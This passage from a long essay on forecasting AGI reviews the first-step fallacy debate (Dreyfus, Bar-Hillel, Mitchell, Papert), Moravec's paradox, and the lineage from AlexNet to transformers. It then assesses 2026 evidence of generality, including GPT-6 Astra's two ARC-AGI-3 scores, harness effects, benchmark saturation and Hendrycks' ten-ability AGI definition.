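The same thing happens within a single problem, because researchers usually solve the easy parts first. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher, described how rapid progress in the first year had convinced many of his colleagues that a working system was close. According to the passage that Dreyfus quotes, they had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard. The number of solved problems was therefore a misleading measure of how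 much work was left.

### The first-step fallacy

Bar-Hillel later turned this observation into a general criticism of AI research. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, quotes a talk in which Bar-Hillel complained that people who get a computer to do something new tend to assume it can soon do it well, with only technical skill needed to get there. Bar-Hillel thought the step from nothing to "a little bit" was much smaller than the step from a little bit to doing it well. The mistaken assumption became known as the first-step fallacy.

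Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel "too generous". He argued that calling something even an easy first step requires a reason to believe that more steps like it would eventually lead to the goal. Bar-Hillel was warning that researchers underestimate how much work remains, whereas Dreyfus doubted that they were taking the right approach.

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early collection of AI papers, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied in 1965 that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim to have made progress towards flying to the moon. He asked whether AI was like approaching the speed of light, where each further gain is possible but harder than the last, or whether it faced a gap that the existing method could not cross.

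Dreyfus used reading machines as one of his examples. In 1957 the translation researcher Reifler promised that within about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 Bar-Hillel reported that the best estimates he knew of put a reliable, versatile print reader about five years away. By 1963 the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger could foresee only machines that read very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript. Dreyfus remarked that when Bar-Hillel made his estimate, the moon flight was science fiction and the print reader was thought to be imminent. Six years later the moon project was well under way, but there was still no versatile print reader.

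Dreyfus returned to the subject in 2012. In a passage Mitchell quotes, he defined the first-step fallacy as the belief that the earliest programs were already on a continuous path to AI, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. He credited his brother Stuart, an engineer, with another version of the comparison, in which the first monkey to climb a tree claims to be making progress towards a moon landing.

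Mitchell describes four fallacies behind overconfident predictions, the first of which is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are claims about three systems. One magazine said Deep Blue had been hailed as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM described its question-answering system Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems", and someone called the 2020 language model GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the obstacle people overlook is common sense.

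Bar-Hillel's warning applies less well to face matching than Dreyfus's does. Between 2014 and 2018, face matchers went from doing the task moderately well to doing it extremely well, which is the large second step Bar-Hillel thought people underestimated. But that progress gives no reason to think further improvements of the same kind, such as a lower false match rate, would lead to a machine that can plan a journey or learn a trade.

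A monkey at the top of a ten-metre tree is ten metres closer to the moon, which is roughly 384,000 kilometres away, but no tree is tall enough to reach it. The comparison with AI is persuasive partly because we know what a flight to the moon requires. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what AGI requires, so the comparison shows that a measurable gain can be irrelevant to a goal, but not that a particular gain in AI is irrelevant to AGI.

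### Replies to the argument

In an early reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the MIT AI researcher Seymour Papert complains that Dreyfus always asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether computers can play chess, when the sensible question is how well a given computer plays. He also accuses Dreyfus of ignoring the size of computers. Even if the machines of the 1950s were too weak for a task, a machine with a thousand or a million times their capacity might not be.

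Papert's most serious charge is that Dreyfus concludes a problem has no solution when one algorithm fails to solve it. This is the first-step fallacy in reverse, since one failure is no better a basis for a forecast than one success. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and according to Papert, a program beat him while the paper was in press. That game was little evidence about AGI, but good evidence against Dreyfus's specific claim.

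Papert also disputed that the field had stagnated. He compared it to aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole aircraft, while later engineers worked on specialised problems and could not have built an aircraft alone. An outsider who judged those later engineers by the aircraft each had built would have concluded that progress had stopped. Papert thought Dreyfus was judging AI researchers this way.

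*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Mitchell treats narrow successes as narrower than they are. Once researchers had solved chess, they could fairly easily apply the techniques to other problems that involve searching a tree of possible moves. According to the review, this is why Google DeepMind got so quickly from AlphaGo, which plays only Go, to MuZero, which also learned chess and dozens of Atari video games. Chollet had written in early November 2019 that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero had no applications outside board games. DeepMind announced MuZero later that month.

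This reply is right about the method. Success at Go made success at Atari games more likely, and someone who regarded AlphaGo as only a Go player would have missed that. But the training method carried over, not the trained program, and engineers used it to train a new program for each game. These games also have a definite score and allow practically unlimited practice, unlike most of people's daily work. AlphaGo should therefore have raised expectations a good deal for other games, but much less for tasks without those advantages.

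The reviewer also denies that GPT-3 belongs on Mitchell's list. Using rough and admittedly arbitrary numbers, the reviewer puts chess at 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 at 1%, so GPT-3 is three factors of ten above chess and two below 100%. But placing everything on one scale assumes the continuum that Dreyfus and Mitchell dispute. A better reason to treat GPT-3 differently is that it could often attempt a new kind of task after reading a few examples in its instructions. This ability, which no face matcher has, is much closer to what a broad test of unfamiliar tasks would measure.

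The chess argument can also support the optimists. If people were wrong to think that chess needed the full range of human thought, they may be wrong about other tasks they expect only AGI to do. Original mathematics was one such task, and general-purpose models now do it. Discovering that a task doesn't need the full range of human thought makes success at it weaker evidence of general ability, but also suggests that machines may be able to do more human tasks without human abilities.

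Weak evidence can add up. In the invented example, the face milestone has a likelihood ratio of 1.19. Ten independent milestones of that strength would multiply the odds by about 5.6 and raise a 10% estimate to 38%. A sceptic who dismissed each one as negligible would end up with an estimate that was far too low.

This works only if the milestones are independent, meaning that once we know whether AGI is near or far, one success does not make the next more likely. Successes in perception often aren't independent. After convolutional networks had learned to read digits and label photographs, they were likely to succeed with faces and traffic signs too, whether AGI was near or far. Ten results from one method may count for little more than the first two or three. A success by a different method, or by the same method on a very different kind of task, would add more.

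The reviewer agrees with Mitchell that the first-step fallacy is real. The reviewer thinks that researchers tend to fit their work too closely to particular tasks, and that they expect progress to continue at the same rate when they should expect diminishing returns.

### What survives

Despite these objections, a forecaster cannot conclude from one superhuman score that AGI is near, because the score was likely whether or not AGI is near, the system was built for the test, and the task was among those AI was most likely to master early. The weakness of this inference doesn't make the conclusion false. A forecaster who already puts the chance that AGI is near at 60%, for other reasons, should raise it to 64% after the face milestone.

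A high face-matching score also doesn't show that this line of research won't lead to AGI. Dreyfus reasonably complained that researchers had given no grounds for calling their work a first step, but he sometimes went further and suggested that their steps might be "strides in the opposite direction". That suggestion needs its own evidence, something more likely to happen if the research weren't leading to AGI. An example would be a method that kept failing on new kinds of task however much data and computing power its developers gave it.

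## When has a perception milestone been a sign of wider progress?

AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest was a turning point for the whole field of AI, even though the network was about as narrow as a face matcher. It could only sort photographs into 1,000 categories, but engineers soon applied much the same method to translation and games, and the general-purpose models of 2026 descend from that method.

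### Moravec's paradox

Robotics offers one argument for taking perception milestones seriously. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers whose programs could already prove theorems. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) calls the result a shock. The reasoning programs worked about as well as first-year college students, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991, two desk-sized computers ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but no robot could reliably find and move ordinary chess pieces.

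Moravec concluded that "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting", an idea now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has spent hundreds of millions of years improving how animals see and move. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so people do it badly and machines can easily catch up. He judged that computers in 1991 roughly matched people at chess and theorem proving but were a million times less capable at perception and movement.

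If Moravec was right, success at perception should be much stronger evidence of wider progress than success at chess, because it reproduces a larger part of what the brain does. In a 1998 passage quoted in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021), he compares human abilities to a landscape that computers are slowly flooding, with chess and theorem proving as foothills and hand-eye coordination and social interaction as high peaks.

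The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it seems true only because of which tasks AI researchers discuss. They ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring how bright an image is, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they automatically fit the paradox. He also notes that people stopped using vision as an example after about 2012.

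The later record supports Narayanan. Programs overtook a practised annotator at labelling photographs in 2015, but they began settling famous open problems in mathematics only about a decade later. The theorem proving that Moravec placed in the foothills was mostly textbook logic. A task's difficulty for machines seems to depend more on how open-ended it is than on whether it involves perception or reasoning, and labelling a photograph from a fixed list is not very open-ended. The paradox is therefore a weak reason to give every perception milestone extra weight, and AlexNet was important because of its method.

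Moravec did not expect much from neural networks. In 1991 he listed them among the fads of the 1980s, along with expert systems and fuzzy logic, and wrote that each had produced simple demonstrations and then failed on real problems.

### What AlexNet was made of

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported an error rate of 15.3% in the 2012 ImageNet contest, with five guesses per image, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Part of that margin came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger collection of 15 million images. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's images gave an error rate of 16.4%, and a single network had 18.2%, still eight points below the runner-up.

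The runner-up summarised small patches of each image using formulas that people had designed, and learned only how to classify the summaries. AlexNet learned both steps from the pixels, using the same basic operations as the digit reader LeNet-5 on a much larger scale. It had 60 million weights and 1.2 million training images, compared with 60,000 weights and 60,000 training images (the MNIST set) for LeNet-5.

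Training a network of this size took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that people bought to draw video game scenes quickly. A GPU can perform many multiplications at once, which suits a convolutional network because most of its computation consists of multiplications that don't depend on one another's results.

Krizhevsky and colleagues also changed how the network learned. Older networks passed each unit's sum through a squashing function that is nearly flat at both ends, so units with very large or very negative sums hardly learned from their errors. AlexNet used max(0, x) instead, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a smaller test, a network with this function reached a given training error six times faster than one with a squashing function. To discourage memorising, Krizhevsky and colleagues switched off a random half of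 the units in two layers at each training step, so that no unit could depend on particular others.

None of this was specific to dogs or cars. In a prologue to the republished paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that most vision researchers had thought such a system had to be carefully designed by hand. A leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The 2012 paper predicted that its results would improve simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

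### Speech, molecules, translation and games

Deep networks had already succeeded at speech. In 2011 a Microsoft team reported that one had cut the word error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. In late 2012 Hinton's group also won a contest to predict which molecules might make good drugs. The team entered late and did not use a detailed database of prior knowledge, according to Mind Hacks' *Advances in artificial intelligence deep learning* (2012). LeCun told the New York Times that such a jump in accuracy was "very rare indeed" (Markoff, 2012, *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*).

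Progress in translation followed in 2014, when Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, and two colleagues at Google trained one network to turn an English sentence into a list of numbers and another to turn that list into French. Their system scored 34.8 on a scale that measures overlap with human translations, compared with 33.3 for an established method that pieced together stored phrases. Google Translate began switching to neural networks in 2016. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) reports that the change improved Google Translate overnight by about as much as the old system had improved in its whole lifetime.

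Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks to choose joystick movements from the pixels of Atari video games. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, acknowledges that the networks matched or beat expert players at many of the games with one group of settings. But he also describes the results as fragile, citing in *Deep Learning* (2018) a test in which a successor system that had learned Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height.

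As with AlphaGo, engineers reused the method and trained new networks. For translation, they also replaced the convolutional design with one that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. All these projects used many-layered networks trained on GPUs with large numbers of examples instead of rules.

### What today's models inherited

The general-purpose models of 2026 keep most of AlexNet's general ingredients, but not the one designed for images.

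| AlexNet, 2012 | Large language models |
|---|---|
| Many layers, all trained together by correcting errors | Kept |
| Graphics processors | Kept, with similar chips, in far larger numbers |
| Training on a broad collection first, then on the target task (two of the seven networks) | Kept, and now standard |
| A human label for every training example | Mostly replaced by predicting the next word |
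| Convolution | Replaced by attention |

Attention is the central operation of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 for translation. The network represents each word as a list of numbers. To update the list for word i, it computes

new listᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ · vⱼ,

where vⱼ is a list computed from word j, and aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that word i gives to word j. The shares add up to 1, and the network computes them from the words themselves. In "the river bank", for example, "bank" might give "river" a share of 0.6, which makes its new list represent land and not a lender. During training, a transformer can process all the words of a passage at once, whereas a network with a running memory has to take them in order. Transformers therefore make much better use of GPUs.

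Training models to predict the next word removed another limit, because the text doesn't need the human labels that every one of AlexNet's training images did. Krizhevsky and colleagues had expected training on unlabelled data to help, but left it out to keep their experiments simple.

Reinforcement learning came into this line of research partly through games. A model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. Developers now use this method to teach language models to reason, especially in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

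Nobody in 2012 could have known that all of these additions would arrive, or that they would work so well together.

### A better ladder

Marcus wrote in The New Yorker in November 2012 that deep learning was a better ladder, but that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon." He repeats the line in *AI isn't over yet nor yet in the right place*, the slides for a later talk. Dreyfus's story of the man in the tree makes the same point.

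Sutskever expected far more. In *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, an interview with David Beyer, he recalls realising as a student that anyone who trained a very large, deep network on a lot of data would "almost necessarily succeed". According to Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, he and a colleague were confident that large ten-layer networks could match people at any perception task that takes a person a tenth of a second.

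Sutskever argued that a large enough ten-layer network should be able to do what the brain does when it recognizes a face. Recognizing a face takes a person about a tenth of a second, and each neuron can fire only about ten times in that period. The brain must therefore do it in about ten steps, each with a great many neurons working in parallel, and a ten-layer network also performs ten parallel steps. The argument shows at most that a suitable network exists, and training might not find it. It also doesn't cover problems that take a person an hour. Language models can take more steps than they have layers by writing out their reasoning, because the whole network runs again for each new piece of text.

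Hinton said in 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything", which Marcus quotes in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024). In the same interview, Hinton added that this would take quite a few more conceptual breakthroughs and gave the transformer as an example of one. That qualification makes his position closer to Marcus's than the short quotation suggests.

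By late 2026 deep learning had advanced much further than Marcus's ladder comparison led readers to expect. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November the evaluation group METR reported that the best public models could complete about half of a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning had no way to learn an abstraction from a spoken or written definition. His example was "schmister", a made-up word for a sister aged between 10 and 21. A current language model can use the word correctly after reading that definition once.

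Marcus (2026) thinks events have proved him right. He says his real claim was that enlarging pure language models would not produce AGI, and that they would need symbolic tools, meaning programs that follow explicit rules. He points out that coding agents such as Claude Code now rely on such tools. This is a fair point about the finished systems, which run code and use other conventional software. But a neural network generates the code and determines the next step after it runs, so these agents also show how much the network has learned. Marcus concedes, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, that his 2022 essay did not anticipate how well a system like OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, might work.

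Optimists made mistakes too. In 2016 Hinton told a conference that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. He was generalizing from one task, reading scans, to a whole job. In 2022 Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus) that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

AlexNet would also have been a poor reason to expect AGI within ten years, even though it was right to expect in 2012 that its method would spread. The ten-year prediction was probably wrong, since no system met most definitions of AGI by 2022, and Morris and colleagues still rated the best general models of 2023 as only Emerging.

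### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) sees AlexNet's success as part of a much longer pattern. He argues that the most effective AI methods have been general ones that improve with more computing power. Researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a task into a program, which helps at first. Then computing gets cheaper, and a method that uses more computing and less human knowledge overtakes theirs. Sutton names search and learning as two types of method that seem to keep improving in this way.

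In another of Sutton's examples, a method that succeeded at a perception task proved useful more widely. In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech-recognition competition. Some entrants gave their programs knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the observable result of a chain of hidden states and estimate the probabilities from recordings. The statistical programs won, and over the following decades statistical methods came to dominate all of language processing.

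In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks (2019) replies that Sutton underestimates how much human ingenuity these systems contain. Convolution, for instance, builds in the human idea that an object remains the same when it moves across an image. Krizhevsky and colleagues similarly wrote that their network needed a lot of prior knowledge to make up for the data it lacked. But this knowledge applies to nearly all images, so engineers could reuse it for faces, X-rays and Atari screens. After attention replaced convolution in language models, even less of the remaining built-in knowledge was specific to one kind of input.

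### Deep Blue and GaussianFace

Deep Blue is a difficult case for Sutton's thesis. He counts its 1997 victory as support for it, because massive search beat programs that relied more on human understanding of chess. The losing researchers complained that brute force "was not a general strategy". Chollet similarly found that almost nothing from Deep Blue carried over to other problems.

Both views make sense if we distinguish search from the machine that carried it out. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) attributes the rise of chess machines mainly to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. This kind of search is a general method, but Deep Blue ran it on chips made for chess, with stored openings and endings and a hand-tuned formula for scoring positions. Engineers would have had to replace nearly all of that to play Go, and nobody knew how to write a good scoring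 formula for Go. Search spread further after AlphaGo combined it with neural networks that had learned to score positions.

Public attention did not show which milestones were signs of wider progress. The essay *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* describes how people followed each move of Deep Blue's chess match on satellite television and pundits around the world debated what it meant. The 2012 ImageNet contest had no comparable audience.

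GaussianFace, the first program to pass the human score on Labeled Faces in the Wild, failed to spread for a different reason. It used Gaussian processes, a general method that statisticians apply to many kinds of prediction. But in its exact form the method compares every training example with every other, and the computing it needs grows with the cube of the number of examples. Ten times as many examples need about 1,000 times as much computing, compared with ten times as much for one pass of network training. Approximations reduce the computing needed, but deep networks could use millions of photographs much more easily, which is probably a large part of why they spread instead.

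### Tests for a new milestone

These cases suggest three questions to ask about a new result, none of which concerns whether it beat people.

*Did people fit the method to the task by hand?* Every method involves some human choices, so the useful measure is how much engineers would have to change for a different task. They would have had to change nearly everything in Deep Blue, but in AlexNet just the training data, the list of categories, and sometimes the arrangement of the layers.

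A perception milestone is a better sign of wider progress when the same method also works on a very different task. A second image benchmark is weak evidence, because a method can depend on properties that all photographs share. The 2012 results on speech and drug molecules were better evidence, although those networks were not copies of AlexNet, so the method did not carry over unchanged. Marcus proposed a harder version of this test in *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions in Artificial Intelligence?*, arguing that if the Atari method were really general, it should also work on robots.

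*Does performance keep rising with more data and computing power?* In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured this for language models. When data and computing were not the limit, the prediction error followed

error ∝ N^(−0.076),

where N is the number of weights. Ten times as many weights therefore multiplied the error by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84. The gain is small, but it held over a very wide range of sizes. Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as understanding them and that the trend might not last. He was right that the formula guaranteed neither, but larger models did turn out to be better at many other tasks.

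| | Fitted by hand | Unlike tasks | More data and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | A little | Yes, with changes to the network | Large gains from both |
| Deep Blue | Heavily | No | Gains from computing |
| GaussianFace | Partly | Yes, for Gaussian processes generally | Gains from data, at a steeply rising cost |

These questions may reflect hindsight, because they were chosen after AlexNet's success was known. That risk is smaller because a reader could have answered them for AlexNet by the end of 2012, before deep learning's successes in translation and Go. But the questions would also have produced false alarms. In the years before AlexNet, many researchers were enthusiastic about training deep networks one layer at a time on unlabelled data. The technique needed little knowledge of the task, worked on both images and speech, and could use as much data as anyone collected. Researchers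 largely abandoned it within a few years, because networks with enough labelled data and computing power did as well without it.

The questions can also lead forecasters to overlook a good method for decades. LeNet-5 used essentially the same method as AlexNet in 1998, and LeCun's first digit network was older still. Anyone who asked in the 1990s whether the method worked on large colour photographs would have got a discouraging answer, because the necessary data and processors did not exist. Moravec's 1991 list of fads included expert systems and fuzzy logic, which never spread as widely as neural networks did about 20 years later. A forecaster who dismissed everything on the list would have been right about most of it but would have missed the great success of neural networks, the most important item.

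A forecaster would probably learn little about methods from a new face-matching record in 2026, because the developers would almost certainly have used a kind of network that everyone in the field already has. The record would be more interesting if the program had learned from a few hundred photographs instead of millions, or if the same training procedure had also worked, unchanged, for teaching a robot to fold clothes.

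## What evidence of generality exists in 2026, and how good is perception?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) notes that this was a claim about history, like dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone. Brockman was not reporting that Astra had passed an OpenAI test for AGI. He had been less specific in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), recorded before the launch. According to Bu's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, he said in that interview that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

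On September 6 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted the words "AGI has arrived". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus's reply, hours later, that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The post was Huang's second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Nvidia has a stake in the claim, because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of its processors, as Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. That stake doesn't make Huang wrong, but his post included nothing that others could check.

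### The AGI Society's comparison

Neither man had named a definition or a test, so the AGI Society, a researchers' association, checked Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds that none of them is generally accepted. They include Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the employment test, in which a system has to do jobs that people are paid to do. Astra has not been tried on some of these. For the imitation game, the Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

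OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs; and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. The Society gives no human baselines beside these figures, so although they show that one model can do many kinds of work, they don't show how it compares with a person.

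The Society also distinguishes Astra from OpenAI's other systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. Crediting Astra with everything OpenAI's models have done treats several systems as one, as people once did with separate programs for recognizing faces, traffic signs and digits.

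Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks that he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is fair, since one is to write books of Pulitzer Prize quality, which very few people can do.

### Games without instructions

The most discussed evidence for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, the foundation that François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop started. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured squares. The player has a few controls, and nobody explains what they do or what counts as winning.

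A player has to try the controls and watch what changes, form an idea of the rules, guess the goal, and then plan a route to it. In one maze game, the player first has to learn to move, then how to deal with guards, and later how to avoid moving patrols. The designers assume only very basic knowledge, so wide reading should help less than it does in an exam.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes everyone who gave up, so the baseline on the harder levels probably reflects a better player than the typical participant.

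Two earlier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### Why Astra has two scores

The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's model. Between moves, it keeps only the notes the model has chosen to write. The other harness uses OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress the record when it gets long.

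| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did almost equally well at every reasoning setting when its reasoning was preserved. Otherwise, its score depended heavily on how much it reasoned at each move, and the low setting did worse than no reasoning at all.

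Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize also revised five of its figures after the launch. The title overstates the case, though, because the harness contained no knowledge of the games. It kept what Astra had already worked out, much as a person playing the same game remembers their thinking from one move to the next. That arguably makes 99.9% the fairer figure by Chaz Firestone's standard of testing people and machines under similar conditions. The standard harness also tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness too. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

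With its reasoning preserved, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has worked out the rules of a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

### Why unfamiliar games are better evidence

Engineers can prepare a face matcher almost completely for its benchmark, but they can't prepare a model for the specific rules of a hidden game. More of a high score on the game must therefore come from abilities the model could use elsewhere.

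The model also has to learn during the test. Astra's weights are fixed, like a face matcher's, but it can work out a new rule within a few moves, store it in its notes and reasoning, and use it on the next level. Some of those notes were in a shorthand that Astra made up for the game to record each object's position and the planned order of moves. Learning new rules this quickly is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, at least inside the game. Astra looks less efficient compared with people if the comparison includes the enormous amount of text it processed before the game.

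It is harder to infer breadth from ARC-AGI-3 alone, because its hundred games are all played on grids. The evidence for breadth is that the same model also solves research-level mathematics problems and operates a computer. The games are still much closer than any face benchmark to the broad test in the Bayes' rule example, which raised an imaginary forecaster's estimate from 10% to 57%. They should count for less than that test, because OpenAI knew the format and anyone can play the public games.

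ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it also warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of what people do.

### When the test becomes a target

A test of unfamiliar tasks becomes less informative as developers become familiar with it. Suppose a company writes 10,000 grid games and trains a model on them. The hidden games will still have new rules, but the model will have practised extensively at pressing unknown buttons on a coloured grid. Its score will rise, and nobody outside the company will know how much of the improvement would carry over to an unfamiliar office or laboratory. There is no evidence that this explains Astra's result, but the score would look much the same if it did.

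The two earlier versions of the benchmark have already been through this cycle. They contain puzzles in which a system studies a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams competed in the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 and the best scored 24%. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 had reached 95%, though the two scores are not directly comparable because contestants had to work within a small computing budget. The following scores are from ARC Prize's leaderboard.

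| Model, September 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 72.9% | 3.26% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash equals GPT-6 on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version, but scores about a third as much on the newest. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats Grok 4.7 on both older versions but does worse on the newest. Some of these gaps may come from the harness, since the GPT-6 score used here is the one with its reasoning preserved. Even so, ARC-AGI-1 scores alone would have suggested that all five models were nearly equal at handling new problems, which is what that benchmark was supposed to measure.

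One defence is to change the test slightly, for example by rewording the questions, and see whether the score drops. Another is to keep writing new tests, as ARC Prize does. Both take more work than reusing a fixed benchmark, and a new test is most informative in the short period before developers have worked on it.

### Ten abilities, scored separately

A different approach is to test many abilities and report a score for each. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% would count as AGI.

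| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but less than half for vision. Its four points for vision came from recognizing what pictures show and generating pictures. It got no points for visual reasoning, such as judging which flat shape would fold into a cube, or for visual scanning, such as finding a path through a maze.

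The total roughly doubled in two years, but none of the gain came from long-term memory. GPT-5 could not learn a new procedure and use it days later unless somebody supplied the instructions again. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers work around such gaps, for instance by giving a model a very long text to work from in place of a memory. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they can make a system look more general than it is. The harness that preserves Astra's reasoning is arguably one of them, since it helps the model through a game but does not change its weights.

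Under this scheme, ARC-AGI-3 would have little effect on a model's total score. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had seven points out of ten. Full marks in that category would have raised its total from 57% to 60%.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten scores equally is a choice. Because the scores are added, a high score in one area can also hide a low score in another. A system with full marks for everything except long-term memory would score 90% and still behave like a person with amnesia. If the scores were multiplied instead, GPT-5's total would be zero, because at least one of its scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing all ten scores.

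Their scoring also depends on judgment, because anyone may grade a system against the task descriptions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises the definition for specifying exactly which people it compares machines with, but finds it unclear whether a task counts as done if a person had to prompt the system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing ten mental faculties, giving each system and a sample of people the same tests so that every score has a human baseline. Its profiles are of hypothetical systems.

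These scores date from 2025 and should not be taken as a description of Astra. Hendrycks and colleagues still list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, uses the same 2025 figures.

### Jagged AGI

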